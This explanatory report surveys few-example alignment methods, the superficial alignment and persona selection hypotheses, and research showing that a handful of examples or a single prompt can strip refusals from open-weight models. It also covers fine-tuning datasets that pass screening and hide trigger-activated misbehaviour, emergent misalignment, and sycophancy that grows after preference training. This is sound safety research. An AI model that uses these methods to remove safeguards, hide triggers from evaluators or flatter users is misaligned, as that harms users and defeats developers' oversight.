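# Few-example alignment methods and the replacement of values in open-weight models

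## How language models are trained, and what access to the weights allows

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that change during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Other developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights and anyone can download, run and alter the model.

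Alignment means giving a model the behaviour its developer wants, such as answering usefully and declining dangerous requests. Much of it is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Some methods need only between one and a thousand examples to change how a model behaves in general, well beyond the topics of the examples. These few-example methods suit developers and academic groups with small budgets, but people with access to the weights can also use them to give a model quite different values.

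### From continuing text to answering people

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts all the weights to make it better at predicting the next token. Nearly everything the model knows comes from this stage. The resulting base model is awkward to talk to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later training stages, explains that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given a question, it may produce five more, because its training text includes exam papers, which list questions one after another.

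Olmo 3 is the best-documented example because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data and intermediate versions along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then on a shorter stretch of long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training for the 32-billion-parameter model. The team deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the second stage, so the line between a base model and a trained assistant is less clear than textbooks suggest.

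The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on prompts paired with good responses and learns to reproduce the responses, still through next-token prediction. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million prompts, mostly mathematics and code. About 90,000 concerned safety and 290 concerned the model's own identity. Other AI models wrote many of the responses, including the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, and the team filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

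Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In the original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better answer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2022 project InstructGPT as the central early case; people preferred its answers to those of much larger base models. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains a later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights directly from the pairs, without a reward model.

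Preference training can work without anyone expressing a preference. For the reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues made 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller. The contrast was meant to improve reasoning, but such contrasts can also affect other behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, at each stage of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The rate more than doubled after preference training and persisted through the next stage. Pairs that contrasted a strong model with a weak one produced more sycophantic agreement than pairs picked by a judge model.

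The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. The data are problems and a way of scoring attempts, with no example answers to copy. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks whether the sum is right or the code runs, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models used about 105,000 prompts at this stage, including some general conversation that a judge model scored. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 64.8 out of 100 on safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after preference training and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the score to 83.6. That is a large increase for a dataset with no safety category, although some safety prompts may have been included in the general conversation.

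Training after the base model uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens and all later training used 45 billion, less than 1% as many.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and for a large model this takes far more memory than running it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which reduces the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model uses W + BA in place of W. The adapter needs only r(d + k) numbers for that matrix, far fewer than the d × k in W, because r is tiny compared with d and k. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the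 American AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that the smallest possible adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, has 3 million parameters, or about 0.04% of the whole. In the paper's experiments, LoRA generally matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when a dataset outgrew the adapter's capacity, and in some cases also when each training step processed a large batch of examples. A thousand examples should be well within the adapter's capacity. The finished adapter is a small file that people can share separately from the model, or merge into the weights so that the model runs no slower than before.

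### Three kinds of access

How much of this machinery an outsider can use depends on where the weights are.

| | Chatting with the model | Fine-tuning through the company's service | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can change | The prompt | The weights, indirectly, by uploading examples | Anything |
| What the developer can monitor | Requests and answers | Training data, the tuned model, its later use | Almost nothing |
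| What the developer can block | An answer, a user, an organisation | A training job or a deployment, as well as later use | Nothing, once someone has a copy |
| What the developer can withdraw | The model | The tuned model, or the whole service | Its own download page |

Chatting with a model does not change its weights, whether through a website or an API, the connection by which other software sends requests to the model. A prompt may get around a refusal, but the model is the same for the next user. The company also sees the requests and responses. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a graded response to suspected abuse, in which the system delays an answer while it runs further checks, stops the answer if a check fails, and in clear cases cuts off the user. A company can also withdraw an update. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found excessive sycophancy and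 encouragement of self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode as its example of what a closed developer can do.

A fine-tuning service gives the customer more power. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer uploads prompts with the desired outputs, the company trains the model, and the customer uses the tuned model without receiving its weights. This lets the company run checks at several points. On its Azure service, Microsoft screens the training data, fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, and tests the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI runs safety checks on fine-tuned models while they are in use.

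*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that these checks can fail, because a harmful dataset can look completely innocuous and the tuned model can pass its evaluation, then misbehave only on a trigger that the attacker knows. For this reason, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The risks do seem closer in what a customer can change, but less so in what the company can undo. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model.

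With open weights, the developer has no such control. It can ship a content filter with the model, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can trivially switch the filter off. They contrast the GPT-4o reversal with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it could not recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* observes that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread. Otherwise the developer has to rely on whatever it built into the weights before release, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

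The same freedom is why people want open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says their attractions include local use, retraining and lower cost. It also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who says open models help prevent a concentration of power. Open models also let outside researchers study safety without a company's permission, and most of the experiments on changing a model's values depend on that access.

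### What a model's values are, and how researchers measure them

In this report, a model's values are the stable pattern in what it endorses, refuses, recommends and pursues across topics. This definition applies whether or not models have inner experience. A sceptic could doubt that models have any such stable pattern, since rewording a question can easily change the answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined that doubt on a large scale in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each model's answers varied between runs, but around a stable centre. For most models, that centre was further from every country's centre than any two countries' centres were from each other. Changing the prompt shifted some leanings. For those it did not shift,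 the team recommends changing the weights, with LoRA or fuller training, so access to the weights matters for values as well as for refusals. One of their measures of stability, the gap between a model's consistency and its accuracy, is weaker evidence because it comes from a test of matching emoji to tweets, which does not obviously involve values.

The questionnaire itself may also be a poor measure of a model's values. Economists who survey people about hypothetical choices have long had to ask whether the answers mean anything, and *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes applying their standards to language models. One standard is to compare the survey with a measure closer to the truth. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, did roughly this with eight open-weight models. They ranked each model's values by two versions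 of a standard questionnaire, and then by the probability it assigned to various value-laden replies to real users' queries. The two questionnaire rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), but their correlation with the ranking from replies was only about 0.3. Human participants' questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies were not simply measuring something unrelated to the questionnaire.

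The likely reason is that the wording of questionnaire items makes their purpose obvious, and a model trained to be agreeable gives the agreeable answer. Song and colleagues found that answers became less consistent when they reworded the items to hide the purpose. Libovický (2026) showed in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that asking a model to reason first, or sampling its answers differently, significantly changes how closely it appears to match human respondents. If a model's questionnaire answers change after fine-tuning, its conduct has therefore not necessarily changed.

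Open-ended answers get closer to ordinary use. The researcher poses a dilemma, lets the model write freely, and has a second model, the judge, score the text. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collected 1,440 such answers from each of ten models and used GPT-4o to rate how far each answer acted on a given value and how far it endorsed that value. The weak point is the judge, which may have biases of its own and may score two models differently because of their writing style rather than their values. In this study the judge's scores correlated at 0.87 with the models' own questionnaire ratings, but this is only partly reassuring because those self-ratings may themselves be inaccurate.

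Researchers usually measure refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in a harmful way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and reports that fine-tuning makes harmfulness scores less consistent when only the random seed or the sampling changes. Small differences between two methods may therefore mean little.

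The larger limitation of the attack success rate is that it measures only how a model responds to harmful requests. A model that refuses them all would have a rate of zero, even if it pushed a political programme on people who asked for help with a cover letter. A model could also answer every harmful request and still hold the same opinions on other topics as before. Evidence that someone has replaced a model's values has to come from its behaviour on ordinary topics, preferably from more than one kind of measure.

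Developers already use chosen examples to give models values that the developers consider good, and few-example methods need a thousand examples or fewer. Could so few examples also give a model any other set of values?

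## Alignment methods that need few examples, and why little data is enough

The suggestion that a few examples could give a model almost any values dates from 2021 and came from researchers trying to make a model less harmful. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, tried to change how the company's GPT-3 family of base models wrote about sensitive subjects. GPT-3's associations with race, religion and gender were often derogatory. Training a separate model for each culture's norms would have cost far too much, and a pretraining corpus that reflected those norms would have been hard to find, so the researchers fine-tuned the existing models on a dataset small enough to write by hand.

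### PALMS: eighty written answers

PALMS has seven steps. The developer picks topics, describes the behaviour it wants on each, writes questions, writes answers that show the behaviour, fine-tunes the model on the pairs, evaluates the result, and improves the weak areas. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight categories, including health, terrorism, relationships and political opinion, and wrote a short position on each. The model should, for example, stay nonpartisan on politics unless human rights or the law were at stake, and treat beauty standards as subjective. The positions followed US law and international human rights law, and the researchers did not present them as universally valid.

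The dataset had 80 questions, with answers of 40 to 340 words each, or at most about 27,000 words in total. Seventy questions were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and only ten were on sensitive categories in which the model had done badly. A professional writer composed the answers. The writer followed outlines for the ten sensitive questions, and the researchers checked the other seventy answers against their positions and corrected them. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the samples herself, and the model's answers were no better than her samples.

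To test whether any well-edited text would have improved GPT-3, the researchers trained a second set of models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, similar in length to the written answers but chosen without regard to any stance. They then put 40 new questions, five per category, to the base models, these control models and the models trained on the 80 answers. Three raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. An automatic scorer rated the same answers for toxicity.

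The models trained on the 80 answers did best on both measures, and the effect grew with size, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. Retraining took the largest model from the highest toxicity of all to the lowest. The control models' toxicity was in between, so good prose explains only part of the improvement. On most tests of ordinary ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its earlier accuracy.

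Retraining changed the models' values only partly. In the terrorism category, the average rating rose from 3.26 to 3.47. When asked whether terrorist attacks could be justified, the base model said yes. The retrained model said no, but then excused some killing of civilians in war. Retraining also replaced some old biases with new ones. In sentence completions about Jewish people, the base models' most typical words were derogatory or referred to genocide, while the retrained models' were about intelligence. Some of the smaller retrained models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

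The most important result for replacing values is how far the training generalised, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set. The researchers speculated that the model was extrapolating from pretraining text that already showed the desired behaviour. If so, they reasoned, that text was broad enough that "nearly any position could theoretically be supported" by the same process. But they tested only one set of positions. They mentioned training a comparison model on the opposite values, which they expected to behave differently, but did not train one. In the version published at NeurIPS, Solaiman and Dennison also caution that a process that extrapolates from pretraining text may have difficulty with cultures that the text under-represents. The claim about "nearly any position" is therefore more plausible for positions that many people have already written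 down.

They also predicted that the number of examples needed for the same change would fall linearly as model size grew exponentially. They had trained every model size on the same 80 answers, and inferred this from the stronger effect in larger models. They varied the number of examples only in small preliminary runs with the largest model, where their measures (punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all) levelled off at about 60 examples. Sixty is therefore a rough estimate of how many examples it takes to teach GPT-3 the form of an answer, and changing the model's values could take more or fewer.

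### LIMA: a thousand examples and a general assistant

PALMS changed what a model wrote on eight groups of topics. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried to make a complete general-purpose assistant with a similarly small dataset. The team, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMa on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They selected 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were as varied as possible, while the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The dataset had about 750,000 tokens. Olmo 3, a later model, was pretrained on about eight million times as many.

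The team then asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. LIMA's answer was as good as or better than that of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples, most likely because LIMA's examples were better. In separate experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied prompts and better responses both raised the scores, but up to sixteen times as much data of the same kind did not.

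Some abilities needed far fewer than a thousand examples. The training set contained only single-turn conversations, and LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten tests. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn dialogues and retrained the model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirteen of the original thousand examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a toxic or malicious request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. These figures are rough because there were so few test prompts, but they suggest that a handful of examples can establish a behaviour without making it reliable.

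This work also provides a little evidence for the prediction that larger models need fewer examples. In preliminary work, the team could train the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, but results were more stable with at least 2,000. The team did not test this systematically.

### Examples in the prompt

Solaiman and Dennison wondered whether fine-tuning on so few examples had any effect that putting the same examples in the prompt would not. They could not test this because the 80 answers did not fit in GPT-3's context window, the amount of text the model could process at once. Learning from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, and it affects only the model's response to that prompt.

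In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three sample exchanges, including one in which the assistant declines a violent request. On a test of 1,000 varied instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their developers' fine-tuned versions, including Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, which had also been trained on human feedback. But a later paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that the three-example prompt did worse than fine-tuning on an established test of conversation, especially with more capable base models, and that adding more good examples narrowed the gap.

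Lin and colleagues also examined which tokens alignment training changes. For each token in an aligned model's answer, they checked how the base model would have ranked it at that position. The token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello" and "However", or words that begin an apology or a refusal. Tokens that conveyed facts were usually ones the base model would have chosen anyway.

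It is easy to read too much into these percentages. At each position, the base model was given everything the aligned model had written so far, so it was continuing an answer that was already aligned. The count also weights every token equally, although the first word of a reply can determine whether the model helps or refuses. A model with very different values might differ from the original in just as few tokens.

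### What "cheap" can mean

People often describe all these methods as cheap, but they save on different things.

| | PALMS | LIMA | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 80, all written for the purpose | 1,000, of which the team wrote 200 | 3, plus general instructions |
| Computing | Fine-tuning models of up to 175 billion parameters | Fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model | No training, but a longer prompt for every request |
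| Skilled work | Choosing positions, outlining and checking answers, one round of revision | Selecting good answers and keeping a uniform tone | Designing the instructions and the style of the examples |

People can write far fewer examples than the model trains on, because another model can write the rest. In character training, for instance, developers write a constitution of a few pages describing the character they want, and a model uses it to generate a training dataset that may be large. Generating the data takes computing time and some checking, but far less labour than writing it by hand.

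The compute needed for fine-tuning depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text, and a thousand examples is very little text. Low-rank adapters also reduce the memory needed. Most of the compute goes into pretraining, which the developer of an open-weight model has already done.

Expertise is harder to measure. Zhou and colleagues named the mental effort of writing good examples as the main limitation of their approach. The failed first attempt at PALMS also suggests that expertise matters, since a dataset of the same kind did poorly when an amateur wrote it. But whoever does this work first can spare later users almost all of the effort by publishing the dataset or an adapter trained on it.

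### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why a thousand examples were enough. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with the people it talks to. A base model has been trained on exam papers, forum quarrels, encyclopedias and patient explanations, and can continue a text in any of these styles. If alignment only selects one of them, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

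The hypothesis mentions formats and capabilities but not values, and it is not obvious whether values are more like formats or capabilities. A model learns many political outlooks and moral codes in pretraining, so choosing among them might take as little data as choosing a tone. But applying a moral code to an unfamiliar case takes judgement, which is closer to a capability. Most tests of the hypothesis have covered style, reasoning, safety and truthfulness, so they provide only indirect evidence about values.

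*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested whether a few examples are enough by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning questions. Accuracy (P) followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. In mathematics and multi-step questions, style and format errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

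Raghavendra and colleagues also found that preference judgements, the kind of evidence LIMA relied on, can be misleading. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics questions, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. It apparently favoured pleasant, well-organised wrong answers over terse correct ones. On multi-step questions the judge did prefer the more accurate model, so its preferences are not always misleading. The researchers conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

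Their results are evidence against the idea that a few examples can bring a model to its best performance. They are weaker evidence against the claim about where abilities come from, because the researchers allow that more training may have taught the models new reasoning skills or how to apply skills they already had.

Another way to test the hypothesis is to restrict which part of the network can change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 2 base models and trained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of token, to imitate the corresponding chat model. If alignment is mostly a matter of word choice, training this layer should recover most of the chat model's alignment.

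Training only the final layer made the models as safe and as free of toxic output as the chat models, as far as the tests could measure. It recovered only 58% of the chat models' improvement in mathematics and 78% of their improvement in truthfulness. Safety behaviour therefore looks more superficial than performance on tasks that depend on knowledge and reasoning. The experiment shows how little of the network has to change, but not how little data is enough, because the final layer was trained on the full output of a model that had already been extensively aligned. The safety tests also measured only whether the models avoided harmful and toxic text, which is a small part of a model's values.

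In the same experiments, training the 7-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's thousand examples made it less safe, raising its average harm score from 3.84 to 4.63. The prompt with three examples lowered the score to 1.29, compared with 1.00 for the chat model. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the content of the examples probably matters more than their number. Nearly all of LIMA's examples show requests being answered, and only 13 are partial or full refusals. A model that gets better at answering requests also gets better at answering harmful ones. The three-example prompt includes a refusal and instructions to be safe.

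### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording, since "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" are all vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a quantity. Take a task T and a target score δ, such as solving 90% of a set of mathematics problems. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the target:

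C(T, δ) = the smallest length of P, over all programs P that score at least δ on T.

Without a language model, a program that could solve 90% of school mathematics problems written in ordinary English would presumably be very long. C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that can do the task when it may use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length. Under the hypothesis, the shortest program for many tasks of practical interest is long without the model and short with it. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model already contains about the task.

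This definition makes the various arguments for the hypothesis comparable. A program can contain a compressed set of training examples with instructions to fine-tune on them, a finished adapter, or a compressed prompt. Any such program's length in bits is an upper limit on the complexity. In the experiments, prompts worked best for very short programs, training examples for medium ones, and adapters for the longest.

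Without modification, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. This partly reconciles the two sides. A small amount of information can produce most of the improvement, as the hypothesis suggests, while the rest may need far more, which fits what Raghavendra and colleagues found. The framework also gives reason to doubt the test that Chen and colleagues used, because changing only the output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

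Later training greatly shortened the program needed for good performance. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the fully trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Part of this difference may be because the later training had included the training data for these tests, though the researchers also tried two other tasks to check for that.

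The definition has limits. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every reported length is an upper limit. The researchers also could not estimate how long a program would have to be without a model. They set no threshold for "short" or "good", so the hypothesis is a matter of degree. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program, so three examples take up few bits even if someone spent weeks choosing them.

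None of the tasks involved values, but the same accounting could apply to values. The score could be the share of answers on ordinary topics that fit a chosen set of values. At six characters a word, the 80 PALMS answers come to no more than about 160 kilobytes of plain text, before any compression. That is a rough upper limit on the information needed to shift GPT-3 as far as PALMS did. The shift was only partial, so teaching the model the full set of positions might have taken more.

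### Personas as competing hypotheses

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, alignment selects something already present in the model. *The Persona Selection Model*, a more recent paper by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), is more specific about what that is. Predicting text means predicting the people in it, so to continue a speech, a quarrel or a novel, a base model has to represent what each character wants and believes. It therefore learns to simulate a great many personas, meaning coherent characters with their own tone, beliefs and values. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not claim the idea as new, and credit several earlier writers.

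In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats training as a change in probabilities. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible personas for the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input with an output, and works as evidence: personas likely to have given that output gain probability and the others lose it. For two personas, with independent examples, Bayes' rule gives

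odds after training = odds before training × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each r is the probability that the first persona would give the answer in that example, divided by the probability that the second would.

A toy calculation illustrates how quickly this can add up, though it is not a finding about how training works. Suppose a persona starts at odds of one to a million against the model's usual persona, and every example favours it by the same factor.

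| Each example favours the new persona by a factor of | Examples needed for even odds | Examples needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 145 | 218 |
| 1.01 | 1,389 | 2,083 |
| 1 | Never | Never |

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against the persona. If each example doubles the persona's odds, ten more examples would be enough for a persona that started a thousand times rarer, at one to a billion. The number depends much more on how clearly each example distinguishes the two personas. An answer that nearly anyone might have given is weak evidence, even if it is well written.

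This explanation fits several of the results above. The encyclopedia snippets in the PALMS control set were neutral on the sensitive topics, so they gave little evidence about the character of whoever was answering. More data of the same kind did not help the small model in the LIMA experiments, perhaps because similar examples repeat the same evidence. The explanation also shows why training could carry over to 34 questions unlike any in the PALMS dataset, because evidence about a persona affects everything that persona would say.

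Training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This broader change does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for the same insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who writes flawed code on request is only following instructions. They also cite a study that found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same pattern is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something already there. They caution that patterns left over from pretraining may simply be the easiest for current methods to find.

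In the online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter objected that the account is too flexible and could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the model trained on it had stayed friendly, people could have counted that as support too. A co-author replied that the training examples look egregious rather than careless, and pointed to another model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter disputed the first point but conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away. The commenter's more general request for surprising predictions made in advance seems fair, and most of the supporting evidence so far came before the theory was stated in its current form.

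The toy calculation also has only two personas. A real model has a great many, and examples that favour the intended persona also favour similar ones, so a dataset meant to produce a stern moralist might produce a sarcastic moralist instead. The dataset needs enough examples to rule out the nearest rival, and a careless dataset may never do so. The calculation also cannot raise the probability of a persona that starts at zero. This matches Solaiman and Dennison's worry about under-represented cultures, and it means that a set of values nobody has written about might take much more data. The persona account also allows for a model to learn new skills in later training, such as the format it uses to operate other software, which it could not learn from a character in a book.

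The arithmetic has a more serious problem when applied to a model that has already had alignment training. PALMS and LIMA both started from base models. The supervised fine-tuning of one Olmo 3 model included about 90,000 safety prompts, and if each had favoured a cautious persona by even a factor of 1.1, no small dataset could reverse the odds. Yet Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples was enough to compromise a model's safety behaviour. Real training evidently does not add up the evidence from each example equally. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that this is partly because fine-tuning usually gives each new document far more weight than pretraining gives each of its documents. A second suggestion was that the result depends on how small a change to the model's weights a new persona requires, as well as on how common that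 persona was in the training text. If so, the amount of alignment training a model has had may be a poor guide to how many examples it takes to undo that training.

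## Removing refusals, and how it differs from replacing values

A 2023 experiment found that ten examples can undo a model's safety training, but the finding is about refusals. Refusal removal makes a model comply with requests its developer trained it to decline. Value replacement gives the model a different set of values, which it acts on even when nobody asks for harm.

A model that has only lost its refusals should handle ordinary requests as it did before. Emergent misalignment shows up in unrelated conversations, so it is closer to value replacement, even if nobody chose the new values. The distinction can't be perfectly sharp, because what a model refuses is part of its values. Removing refusals always changes that part, and the two cases differ in how much else changes.

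Removing refusals also adds no knowledge or skill. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguished removing refusals from adding skill when they tested what attackers could make of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Training one version to stop refusing brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% and left its general ability intact. Making the model better at biology and cybersecurity took much more work and specialist data, and the team assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of the team's own biology tests.

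Test scores can make the two changes hard to tell apart, because a model that declines to answer scores zero whatever it knows. The released gpt-oss-120b declined to answer questions on one biology test, so part of its later improvement came simply from answering. It is also a mistake to treat every model without refusals as dangerous. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) notes that a lower refusal rate is necessary for harmful capability but not sufficient.

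Prompting a model, even to play a role with different values, leaves its weights unchanged, and the model may still refuse, so prompting neither removes refusals nor replaces values.

### How few examples refusal removal has needed

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the ten-example experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 chat model directly. They gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

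| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

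The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own general instructions to the model. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was nearly as effective as using a hundred, and cost less than 20 US cents. OpenAI's screening of training data stopped none of these fine-tuning jobs. The ten examples with no openly harmful content also passed every other filter the researchers tried. Those examples came with an instruction that usually failed on the original models but worked after fine-tuning, which illustrates how a prompt differs from a change to the weights.

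When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful examples in the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. A company can add safety examples to every job on its fine-tuning service, but someone who holds the weights can leave them out.

In *GRP-Obliteration* (February 2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the number of training examples to one, a single prompt without an example answer. They reversed the goal of a training method used for alignment and applied it to each of 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The prompt concerned a fairly mild kind of harm, but the effect extended to many other kinds. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, complied with 13% of the requests on a test covering 44 categories of harm. Afterward, it complied with 93% overall and at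 least 60% in every category.

The models mostly kept their general ability. On five of six standard tests, the one-prompt version of GPT-OSS-20B scored about as well as the original or better. On the sixth, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions, its score fell from 0.69 to 0.59. Removing refusals sometimes reduces ability more than this, but it can also reduce it less. Some methods edit the weights without any training, and Halloran found that general ability fell by only 2.2% on average across six models.

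Counting only one prompt is slightly misleading because the training goal also carries information, so a prompt with a goal attached is not directly comparable to a single written example in a dataset like LIMA's. Still, an attacker needs almost no data, and a filter that looks for harmful datasets would have very little to find.

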